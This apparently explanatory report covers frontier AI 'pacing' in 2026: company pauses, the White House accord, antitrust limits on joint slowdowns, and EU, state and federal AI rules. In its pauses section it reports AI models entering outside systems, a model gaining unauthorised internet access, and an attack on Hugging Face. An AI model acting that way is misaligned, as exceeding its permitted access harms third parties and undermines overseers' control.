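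The other chief executives' replies varied. Altman said pacing had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks, The Indian Express reported. Musk wrote "Dario is right". According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, neither man endorsed the full plan. Hassabis also expressed support, according to Alberto. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, telling the laboratories to police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a partisan article critical of Amodei.

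No joint limit came out of this exchange. The only specific commitment that a rival matched was the one on evaluators.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back some of their own work in 2026. Nearly all the information in this table comes from the companies themselves.

| When | Company | What it stopped or held back | Stated reason or occasion | How long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of its Mythos models | Their skill at finding and exploiting software flaws | About four months |
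| August | OpenAI | Training that prepares its latest models for release | Safety work after the Hugging Face attack | Two weeks |
| August | Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments | Safety work after its models had entered outside systems | Several weeks |
| September | OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | A model had gained unauthorised internet access | No end date announced |
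| November to January | Anthropic | The main training run of its next model | Better security and alignment, with no incident behind it | At least six weeks |

Exame, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI shelved the planned successor to its GPT-6 Astra model in September after the successor did worse in safety tests.

These stops show that a frontier developer can hold back for a while without a promise from its rivals. OpenAI says its September pause had a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Amodei claims that Anthropic probably gave up a significant part of a several-month lead by withholding the Mythos models. Neither company has published figures that would let an outsider check these claims.

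Three of the five stops in the table followed an incident at the company that stopped. A developer whose models have just broken into somebody else's computers has its own reasons to stop, including legal liability and customer trust. It would probably have stopped for a time whatever its rivals did, so these stops are poor evidence that it would keep an agreement that mainly benefited others. Anthropic's delay in November is better evidence. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports Amodei's statement that no security incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted it.

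Amodei would consider six weeks a substantial delay, since the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. But it looks smaller given how fast Anthropic is now moving. In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and estimated that perhaps 80% of the speedup came from AI doing AI research. According to Freedom Bunker, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.

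Rivals did not pause in response. The same article reports that Google released four frontier models in its Gemini 4 series between mid-October and 18 November. The two companies that paused also kept selling new products. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's September essay and two more powerful models on 9 November. "We called for pacing, not pausing," Dianne Penn, its head of product management for research, told CNBC.

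Outsiders can't easily confirm that a pause took place, either. The blog Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for the training run or will see the day it begins. Anthropic told investors in its October IPO prospectus that it had delayed a training run by more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus would carry legal risk, so the blog accepts that there was some delay. But Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough to continue.

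In their November essay, Altman and Brockman say that OpenAI makes major safety decisions without knowing whether rival labs follow comparable standards. If a lab pauses but its rivals cannot see that it has, they have no assurance and so no reason to pause too.

### What Anthropic does on its own

Amodei's second essay, published on 30 November, proposes federal legislation and lists steps that Anthropic has taken voluntarily. Mathur describes most of these steps in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Besides delaying the training run, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and monitoring, and is moving more than 100 others. It has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems and built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It also assesses the risks before more powerful training runs, and is holding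 back general releases of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better.

The most relevant step for pacing is a new waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for 14 days in research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security work is exempt. The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model helps build the next and to give people time to study a new model first. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself draws the line between capability and safety research, so it could decide that useful work is exempt.

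Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, but his own company's wait is 14 days. The gap gives a rough idea of how much longer one developer is willing to wait if its rivals must too. Amodei says voluntary commitments are not enough, because a single careless company could endanger the public.

Anthropic and OpenAI's promise of embedded evaluators is also more limited than it first sounded. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi calls it an excellent commitment but says that neither company gives evaluators the full access an employee has, partly because each has intellectual property to protect.

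Amodei still believes that a careful company can change its competitors through what he calls a race to the top. When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Precautions that are easy to adopt could plausibly spread this way, since a company that adopts one can hire better people. A slower pace of development is harder to spread, because many recruits want to work on the most capable models.

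### The White House accord

The widest company agreement so far is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, also titled the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Brockman signed for OpenAI. ANI's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its terms at length.

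Each company promised four layers of control. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cyber, biological and chemical threats, and make sure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team will check that these controls work, and an independent outside auditor or evaluator will assess them. An independent board committee will receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

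Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. Its text acknowledges that legislators may later turn the four layers into law. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, so two companies could pass their audits after very different checks. Londono (2026) welcomes the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

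All the leading American developers signed the accord, but no Chinese company did. It requires only modest changes, since, according to thezvi, the major laboratories already tested their models before release and used outside testers. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduces a post in which Zuckerberg, who had warned against a cartel, praised the accord as "a significant positive step". It was probably easier for him to sign because the accord does not limit how fast Meta may develop AI.

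The regular meetings could matter more than the four layers. Altman has cited the promise to set common standards as a basis for discussing perplexity, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*. If the companies negotiated a limit at those meetings, the accord would have helped produce a much deeper agreement.

Advocates of regulation doubt that self-policing is enough. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, says oversight becomes harder as models grow more powerful (AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026)).

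### Self-regulation in other industries

The American chemical industry tried a similar approach for much longer. In 1984 a gas leak from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and in 1989 the industry's US trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme of safety and environmental codes that all its members had to accept. In the programme's first decade, the association did not require outside inspections or expel members that failed to meet the codes.

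Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the results of Responsible Care in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They followed roughly 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996, using the emissions that US plants must report to the government. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of its size and sector. Members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit penalties, because some firms join for the reputation and leave the effort to others.

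Firms chose whether to belong, so the comparison cannot prove that membership itself slowed them down. In a 2013 study, Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to address this problem by comparing members' plants with statistically similar plants of other firms between 1988 and 2001, and found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16%. The White House accord goes a little further than the early programme because it requires outside auditors, but each company can choose its own, and it sets no penalty for a bad result.

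Nuclear power gives a much more encouraging example. After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US nuclear plant operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its inspectors visit each plant about every two years and grade it. The chief executives learn one another's grades at a private annual meeting, and the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums. The typical American reactor had about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 and fewer than one a year by 2000.

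The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission tightened its own rules over the same period, so INPO does not deserve all the credit. INPO also relied on the regulator's power. INPO's inspectors had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the owner changed little. In March 1987 the commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then condemned the owner's management too, and the company's top executives left the following year.

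AI companies lack two advantages that helped nuclear operators cooperate. No American regulator can yet close a frontier laboratory as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the Peach Bottom plant. Most utilities at the time were also regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without losing business. Nuclear operators also had a strong shared motive, because an accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The Hugging Face incident gave AI companies a little of this motive, but the motive is weaker in an industry that has suffered only minor damage.

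Biologists have managed to pause some of their own research. In July 1974 Paul Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms. No researcher is known to have broken the pause before February 1975, when about 140 researchers met at Asilomar in California. They agreed that most of the work could resume, with stricter safety precautions for more dangerous experiments, but that the most hazardous experiments should remain off limits. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, turned this approach into rules for the scientists it funded.

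People who want scientists to restrain themselves often take Asilomar as their model, and it showed that a whole field can stop briefly without a law. But the conditions were unusually favourable. The pause covered only some experiments and lasted about seven months. The researchers competed for credit rather than for billions of dollars in revenue, and most depended on public funders that could have cut off anyone who cheated.

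### Whom company agreements serve

Critics also suspect that safety agreements help the largest companies keep out competitors. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video company Argil, argues that frontier laboratories that can afford large legal teams would write the rules and shut others out, Freedom Bunker reports. The Global Times made a similar charge of "regulatory monopolies" when it attacked Amodei's plan, Alberto reports. Others saw the September essay as marketing before Anthropic's flotation, which raised $81.3 billion in November.

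Alberto replies that Amodei was calling for safety regulation long before he had the power to impose it, and that a commercial interest does not make him dishonest. Motives are in any case a poor guide to the effects of an agreement, since a company may sincerely want a rule that also protects its position.

Which companies gain from an agreement depends largely on the kind of limit it sets. A requirement to host evaluators and commission audits favours incumbents, because rich companies can afford it more easily, unless it applies only to the few developers at the frontier. A ceiling on capability favours the companies that are behind, since the leaders have to wait below it while the others catch up. A fixed waiting period after each new model is harder to classify, because it delays every developer bound by it equally but gives developers outside the agreement time to close the gap.

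The most demanding proposals are the least open to the charge of favouring incumbents, because OpenAI and Anthropic would lose part of their lead. They are also the most likely to look like a cartel, because competitors would be agreeing to limit what they produce.

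## Whether competition law lets AI companies agree to slow down

American competition (antitrust) law leaves AI companies fairly free to share safety information, but a binding agreement to slow development together would probably break it. The legal risk grows with how much an agreement requires of the companies. A company that decides on its own to slow down runs no such risk, so the pauses of 2026 raised no antitrust problem if each company made its decision independently.

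### Section 1 and its two tests

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy in restraint of trade. Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court has long read the section as banning only unreasonable restraints. Courts have two ways to decide whether a restraint is unreasonable.

Courts condemn some agreements outright, or "per se", because agreements of that type almost always harm competition. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up a market or limit output. The plaintiff has to prove only that rivals made the agreement, and the court will not consider their reasons for making it.

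Courts judge most other agreements by weighing their effects, a test called the "rule of reason". The plaintiff must show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can then show that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much. In published advice for companies considering a pacing agreement, the law firm Holland & Knight says it thinks the choice of test would decide the outcome.

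The Justice Department can prosecute violations of Section 1 as crimes. Private plaintiffs, such as a company's customers, can also sue, and they receive three times their losses if they win.

### Where four safety agreements fall

| Agreement | Likely treatment | What would raise the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Reports that reveal costs, training plans or release dates |
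| Common test methods | Rule of reason, usually lawful | Tests that shut out smaller developers |
| A shared release threshold | Uncertain | A binding promise to hold back any model above it |
| A cap on the pace of training | Possibly illegal per se, and hard to defend under either test | A cap that is not part of a wider joint project |

Sharing incident reports has the clearest precedent. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, said that companies could generally share technical information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover flaws in AI models and reports of misuse. It also says that the 2014 policy does not settle whether rivals may coordinate their release dates or the pace of development.

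Common test methods resemble the technical standards that many industries write together. Such standards become unlawful when companies use them to keep out a competitor. In 1980, makers of steel electrical conduit recruited 230 people to join a fire-safety association and vote against allowing plastic conduit in its electrical code. A plastic conduit maker sued one of the steel companies and won, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988).

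The competition-law risk of a release threshold depends largely on who decides what happens to a model that crosses it. If developers agree on how to measure a danger but each decide for themselves whether to release the model, they have something close to a technical standard, whereas promising one another not to release it is an agreement to keep a product off the market. The Seoul commitments largely avoided this problem because each company set its own threshold.

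A cap on the pace of training carries the most antitrust risk, and antitrust law also makes the cap harder to enforce. A court will not enforce an unlawful contract against a company that breaks it. If the other signatories jointly refuse to do business with that company, they risk another lawsuit for organising a boycott. Checking compliance could also create legal risk, because rivals would have to learn about each other's training plans.

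### The argument that a pacing pact is unlawful

The argument has five premises:

1. Frontier developers compete with one another.
2. A pacing pact is an agreement between them, not a set of independent decisions.
3. Slowing the development of models limits output.
4. The limit is not a necessary part of a wider, lawful project.
5. The danger of going faster does not excuse the limit.

It would be hard to deny that the developers compete, since they sell similar models to the same customers.

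Whether they have made an agreement is more open to dispute. Companies may watch one another and act alike without agreeing to anything. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court threw out a lawsuit that alleged little more than similar behaviour by telephone companies. But rivals can make an agreement without signing a document or holding a meeting. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent several film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and proposed restrictions on rival cinemas. The distributors went along with the proposal, and the Court found a conspiracy. A public pledge to slow down if rivals do the same, followed by matching pledges and an actual slowdown, could look quite similar to what the distributors did.

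The premise about output is easier to attack. A pacing pact need not reduce the number of subscriptions a company sells, because it delays better models rather than withdrawing existing ones. But companies also compete on innovation. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls. They settled, so no court ruled on the theory. AI companies could argue that a slower pace would give customers more reliable products, which a court could count as a benefit to competition. They would have to explain why they couldn't each offer more reliable products without a pact. Courts also condemn outright only the kinds of agreement they know well, so a judge might apply the rule of reason to something as new as a training cap.

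An agreed limit may be lawful if a legitimate joint project needs it. For example, developers that build a secret safety test together could agree not to train their models on the answers. A cap on all frontier training would go far beyond what such a project needs. Holland & Knight contrasts a collective promise to slow down with joint investment in safety research by companies that still set their own timetables.

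*National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) is the leading case on whether competitors can justify an agreement by arguing that competition is dangerous. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price before a client had chosen one of them. The society argued that bidding would push engineers to do cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether bidding was dangerous. It held that the rule of reason doesn't allow defendants to argue that competition itself is harmful, and that they should take such arguments to Congress.

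The Court considered public safety and said that exceptions for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute. Supporters of pacing might reply that AI is different because its worst harms may fall on people who are not customers. The Court assumed that buyers weigh safety along with price, but Hugging Face, for example, had no say in OpenAI's tests. However, this kind of risk is not unique to AI, since a badly designed bridge also endangers people who never hired the engineer.

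The choice between the two tests therefore matters less than Holland & Knight suggests. Under the rule of reason, AI companies could dispute that a cap harms competition, but they could not defend it by arguing that it prevents a catastrophe. This makes the antitrust case against a binding cap strong. The case against public statements in favour of slowing down is much weaker, because it would be hard to prove that the companies had agreed to limit anything.

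### Buist v. Anthropic

Four paying subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed the first lawsuit to test these arguments, *Buist v. Anthropic*, on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (which many reports still call xAI) in a federal court in northern California. They claim that the companies agreed to slow down and thereby reduced the value of paid subscriptions, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. They seek triple damages and an injunction, and want to represent all paying subscribers in the United States.

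The plaintiffs accept that a company may slow down for safety on its own, and that companies may ask the government for regulation or an exemption, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026) explains. They do not claim that the danger is invented, but they argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument closely follows the reasoning in *Professional Engineers*.

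The plaintiffs' evidence consists of press reports and the executives' public statements. They claim that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*). They treat Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance.

The plaintiffs also conclude from the companies' remarks about antitrust law that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. Two days later, Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption. The next day, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks.

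These statements are rather weak evidence that the companies agreed to slow down. Altman endorsed pacing but promised only to let evaluators in. His remark about not waiting, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*, followed a sentence welcoming federal safety requirements and set no limit on speed. Lehane also spoke about safety work. The plaintiffs also cite the July statement in which employees of AI companies asked governments to act, but antitrust law generally does not punish people for petitioning the government.

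Harm is also hard to show. Subscriptions can hardly have lost much value in the six days before the plaintiffs sued, and Google and Anthropic have both released more powerful models since. The plaintiffs' case would be much stronger if the court let them demand internal records and those records showed that the companies had discussed limits on training.

The court has not yet decided whether the companies made an agreement or, if they did, whether it was unlawful. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and invoked arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself.

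### How European law differs

European Union law gives companies more room to argue that an agreement benefits the public, but it is no more lenient toward agreements to hold back technology. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union expressly prohibits agreements that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the cartel.

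The same article allows a restrictive agreement if it improves production or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to let washing machine makers agree to stop producing their least efficient models, and it counted the environmental benefit. AI companies could therefore make a safety argument in Europe that American courts would probably refuse to consider. They would still have to prove that the agreement was necessary, and an American exemption would not protect them from a European fine.

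### Guidance, joint research and exemptions

US antitrust agencies have offered companies less guidance since December 2024, when they withdrew their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors without replacing them. Those guidelines included a safety zone for joint research if at least three other independent research efforts remained. A company that wants more certainty can still describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan.

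Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's antitrust division, said on 17 September that it was considering updating the 2014 cyber policy to cover AI. He also said that no AI company had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But guidance only describes how the agencies intend to use their own powers. Judges may find it persuasive, but it cannot stop a private lawsuit such as *Buist*.

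The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers some protection against private plaintiffs. Courts must judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and if the partners notify the agencies within 90 days of signing their agreement, a successful plaintiff can recover only its actual losses rather than triple that amount. These protections would suit a joint project on alignment or testing. However, the act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict a partner's other research, unless the restriction is needed to protect the venture's confidential information. A pacing pact restricts that other research, so companies could not protect the pact by attaching it to a joint safety project.

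Congress could go further and pass an exemption. Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, have proposed letting AI companies share information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and Chinese attempts to steal data, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google On AI Safety*. Earlier in 2026, senators secured a place for a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill, according to Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*. The Banks and Schiff proposal would cover information sharing, which is already the safest kind of cooperation under competition law, but would not let companies agree to cap training.

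### Whether companies need an exemption

Most officials and experts who have spoken on the matter oppose an exemption. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time. He thinks both could protect the leading companies from new competitors. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, argues that the law already permits genuine cooperation on safety. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the antitrust lawyer Miller also finds more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

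In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published the anonymous views of a group of antitrust experts. Most preferred guidance over an exemption. One warned that industries have long used safety as a pretext for standards that suppress competition, and another wanted the government to regulate frontier models in advance instead.

These are good reasons not to exempt information sharing or testing, which companies can mostly do already, but they don't show that companies could lawfully agree on a cap. The expert who raised *Professional Engineers* thought the ruling arguably prevents courts from weighing safety against lost competition. Guidance could not change that or protect companies from triple damages. If joint pacing is desirable and companies are to arrange it themselves, they probably need permission from Congress.

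Amodei's request for a waiver covering "certain kinds of safety conversations" may be too narrow to cover an agreement to slow down. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October AI companies had also approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. A broad exemption would remove the legal obstacle, but it would also make Ferguson's objection much more serious, because companies could use it to delay products or exclude smaller rivals. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring public supervision and an expiry date.

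### Government orders instead of agreement

Informal government encouragement does not make a pact lawful. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies accused of raising prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their buying programme. The Supreme Court said tacit approval gave them no immunity. President Trump's signature on the White House accord would therefore be a poor defence if the companies later used its regular meetings to agree on a capability limit.

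Section 708 of the Defense Production Act already lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements between companies for national defence, and gives participants a legal defence against antitrust claims if they follow the approved plan. The government used it in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. An AI agreement of this kind would need the president's support, and Trump has called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax.

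Courts could also order companies to stop. On 12 November 2026, four non-profit groups asked a California court to halt new models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX until safety measures catch up, according to HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*. Four of these companies are also defending a separate lawsuit for allegedly slowing down together.

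Legislation avoids the problem because companies that obey the same law have not made an agreement with one another. The Supreme Court applied this principle in *Fisher v. City of Berkeley* (1986), when it held that the city's rent controls were not price fixing by landlords. A federal law could therefore impose the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants after each new frontier model, even though the companies might violate antitrust law if they agreed to the same wait themselves.

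## National and state regulation

A law can require every AI developer in a market to take the same precautions, so that no company loses business by being the only careful one. The state can also punish developers that break the rules, which companies that sign an agreement with each other cannot do. So far, governments have mostly required developers to disclose what they are doing. As of early December 2026, no law in the United States, the European Union or China limited how fast a company may develop more capable models.

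### How a rule changes the race

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a developer with a careful rival gets 5 points for racing and 3 for being careful. Suppose a regulator catches a racing developer with probability q and fines it F points, so the expected fine is qF. Racing against a careful rival then yields 5 − qF on average, which is less than 3 if qF is more than 2. If the rival races, the developer gets 0 for being careful and an average of 1 − qF for racing, so an expected fine above 1 is enough. An expected fine above 2 therefore makes being careful the better choice whatever the rival does. If the regulator catches half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 4 points.

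Real fines may be far too small to have this effect. The maximum fine under California's frontier AI law is $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it went public in November. An order to stop doesn't have this weakness, because it removes the gain from racing instead of charging for it.

Courts can also make developers pay for the harm they cause. Because this liability grows with the damage, companies have a reason to be careful even about dangers that no legislator foresaw. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and the attack Amodei fears would cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Fox News' *AI raises the stakes for national security*, an opinion piece in favour of a federal standard, adds that liability punishes companies only after the harm has happened. According to the passages that thezvi quotes from his November essay, Amodei would keep existing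 liability alongside new regulation, and he does not think that complying with the regulation should protect a company from being sued.

### Disclosure, audits, approval and limits

Disclosure laws make a developer publish its safety plans and report dangerous incidents. Complying takes little effort, and rivals learn something about each other's precautions, but the laws depend on companies being candid. Thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for California's law alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy, and takes this as a sign that a company may file one document for the regulator and work from another. In a June 2026 essay, Amodei described transparency laws as a way to prepare for later action and said they were not enough.

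An outside auditor may check only that a company follows its own safety plan, in which case a company with a weak plan can pass easily. Judging whether the plan itself is good enough is a stricter test, but it is much harder to do.

In June Amodei proposed requiring AI models to be approved before release, under a system based on American aircraft inspection. Qualified third parties would test each model for four kinds of danger, and a government agency could block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk (The Decoder, *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). The same month, President Trump chose a voluntary system, signing an order that asks companies to submit frontier models for government review 30 days before full release (Burg and Worcester, 2026, *Trump Signs Order Seeking Voluntary Review of Top AI Models*).

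Limits on development apply before a model reaches any customer. They can be capability ceilings, waiting periods or bans on certain kinds of training. Only these limits directly slow the loop in which AI models help build their successors.

Disclosure and audits could be enough in a stag hunt, but in a prisoner's dilemma the law would also need a penalty or a power to stop the model.

### What the laws in force require

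The table compares four sets of rules. The thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ refer to the number of calculations a developer uses to train a model.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it demands | Largest penalty | Can it stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Companies that offer such models in the EU, with stricter duties above 10²⁵ | Testing, reduction of serious risks, incident reports, cybersecurity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, on the EU market |
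| California's SB 53 | Developers of models above 10²⁶, with most duties only for those with revenue above $500 million | A published safety framework, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers | A published safety framework, faster incident reports | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | No |
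| China's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI | Services offered to the public in mainland China | Security assessment and registration before launch, control of content | Suspension of the service, plus fines under other laws | Yes, if the public can use it |

The European Union has the strongest of these powers over frontier models. The duties its AI Act places on developers of general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines. A company with a turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million. The Commission can also order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. But the Act generally does not cover a model that a company uses only internally, so a developer could keep its most capable model off the European market and still use it for research.

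California's SB 53 goes a little further by requiring large developers to send the state's emergency office summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The state can fine a developer that fails to do so, but the law does not let it halt a model, however serious the reported risk.

The version of New York's law that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a milder version, much closer to California's law, without this ban.

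Illinois has also adopted a frontier safety law, SB 315. In its *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of a federal bill, the office of Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as closely related statutes.

California's SB 813, as State Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices. A certified developer would gain a defence if somebody sued it over harm its model had caused. Certification would be voluntary, so the bill relied on this reward rather than a fine. The danger is that developers would choose the most lenient certifier, and that victims would find it harder to win compensation when the certifier had made a mistake.

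China comes closest to requiring approval before release. A company offering a generative AI service that can influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and register the service with the authorities. These checks are largely about political and illegal content, and the rules exempt research on systems that are not offered to the public. China's AI Safety Governance Framework warns of AI improving itself at an accelerating rate, as Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) notes, but the framework is non-binding guidance. Because of the required assessment, Beijing can keep a chatbot from the public more easily than Washington can, but China's published AI rules do not limit what a laboratory trains in private.

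In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority showed that a government can take a leading AI product off a national market. It ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI made ChatGPT unavailable in the country. The service returned about four weeks later with new privacy notices and controls. Because this was a privacy dispute over a product already in public use, it is weak evidence of whether a regulator would detect a dangerous model inside a laboratory in time.

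### Washington against the states

Since 2025, the main American dispute over AI regulation has been whether the federal government or the states should regulate, and much less how strict the rules should be. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. The moratorium would have blocked state rules without adding any federal safety rules to replace them. A second attempt at preemption, in the annual defence bill, failed later that year.

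President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress. His Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and barred states with "onerous" AI laws from part of a federal broadband fund (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). Alan Butler, director of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that a president has no authority to eliminate state laws (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI*, 2026).

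Federal pressure has still affected state law. In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued to block it in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case. Three weeks later, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement that dropped the original law's duty of care and risk assessments, according to lockestep1776's *Fifty Legislatures, One Machine*.

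The White House stopped a frontier AI safety bill in Utah with little more than a letter. The bill, proposed by Republican State Representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The administration called it "unfixable" in February 2026, and it died in the state senate after passing a House committee unanimously (Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026)). Fiefia then unseated a sitting senator from his own party, and he plans to reintroduce the legislation.

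Members of both parties oppose preemption. In June 2026, 203 state legislators from 42 states, 98 of them Republicans, signed a letter against a draft federal bill that would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, and Trahan wrote the draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," Fiefia said in December (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

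### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan split their draft into separate bills and introduced the part on catastrophic risk on 23 July 2026 as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. The Act covers any developer that has trained a model using more than 10²⁶ calculations and imposes greater duties on larger developers.

All frontier developers would have to publish a report on each new model and tell the government about critical safety incidents. Those with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether they follow it. Developers with revenue above $5 billion and more than $10 billion of such spending would have to let a licensed outside organisation judge whether the framework is good enough. Trahan's office puts the penalty at up to $1 million per violation per day.

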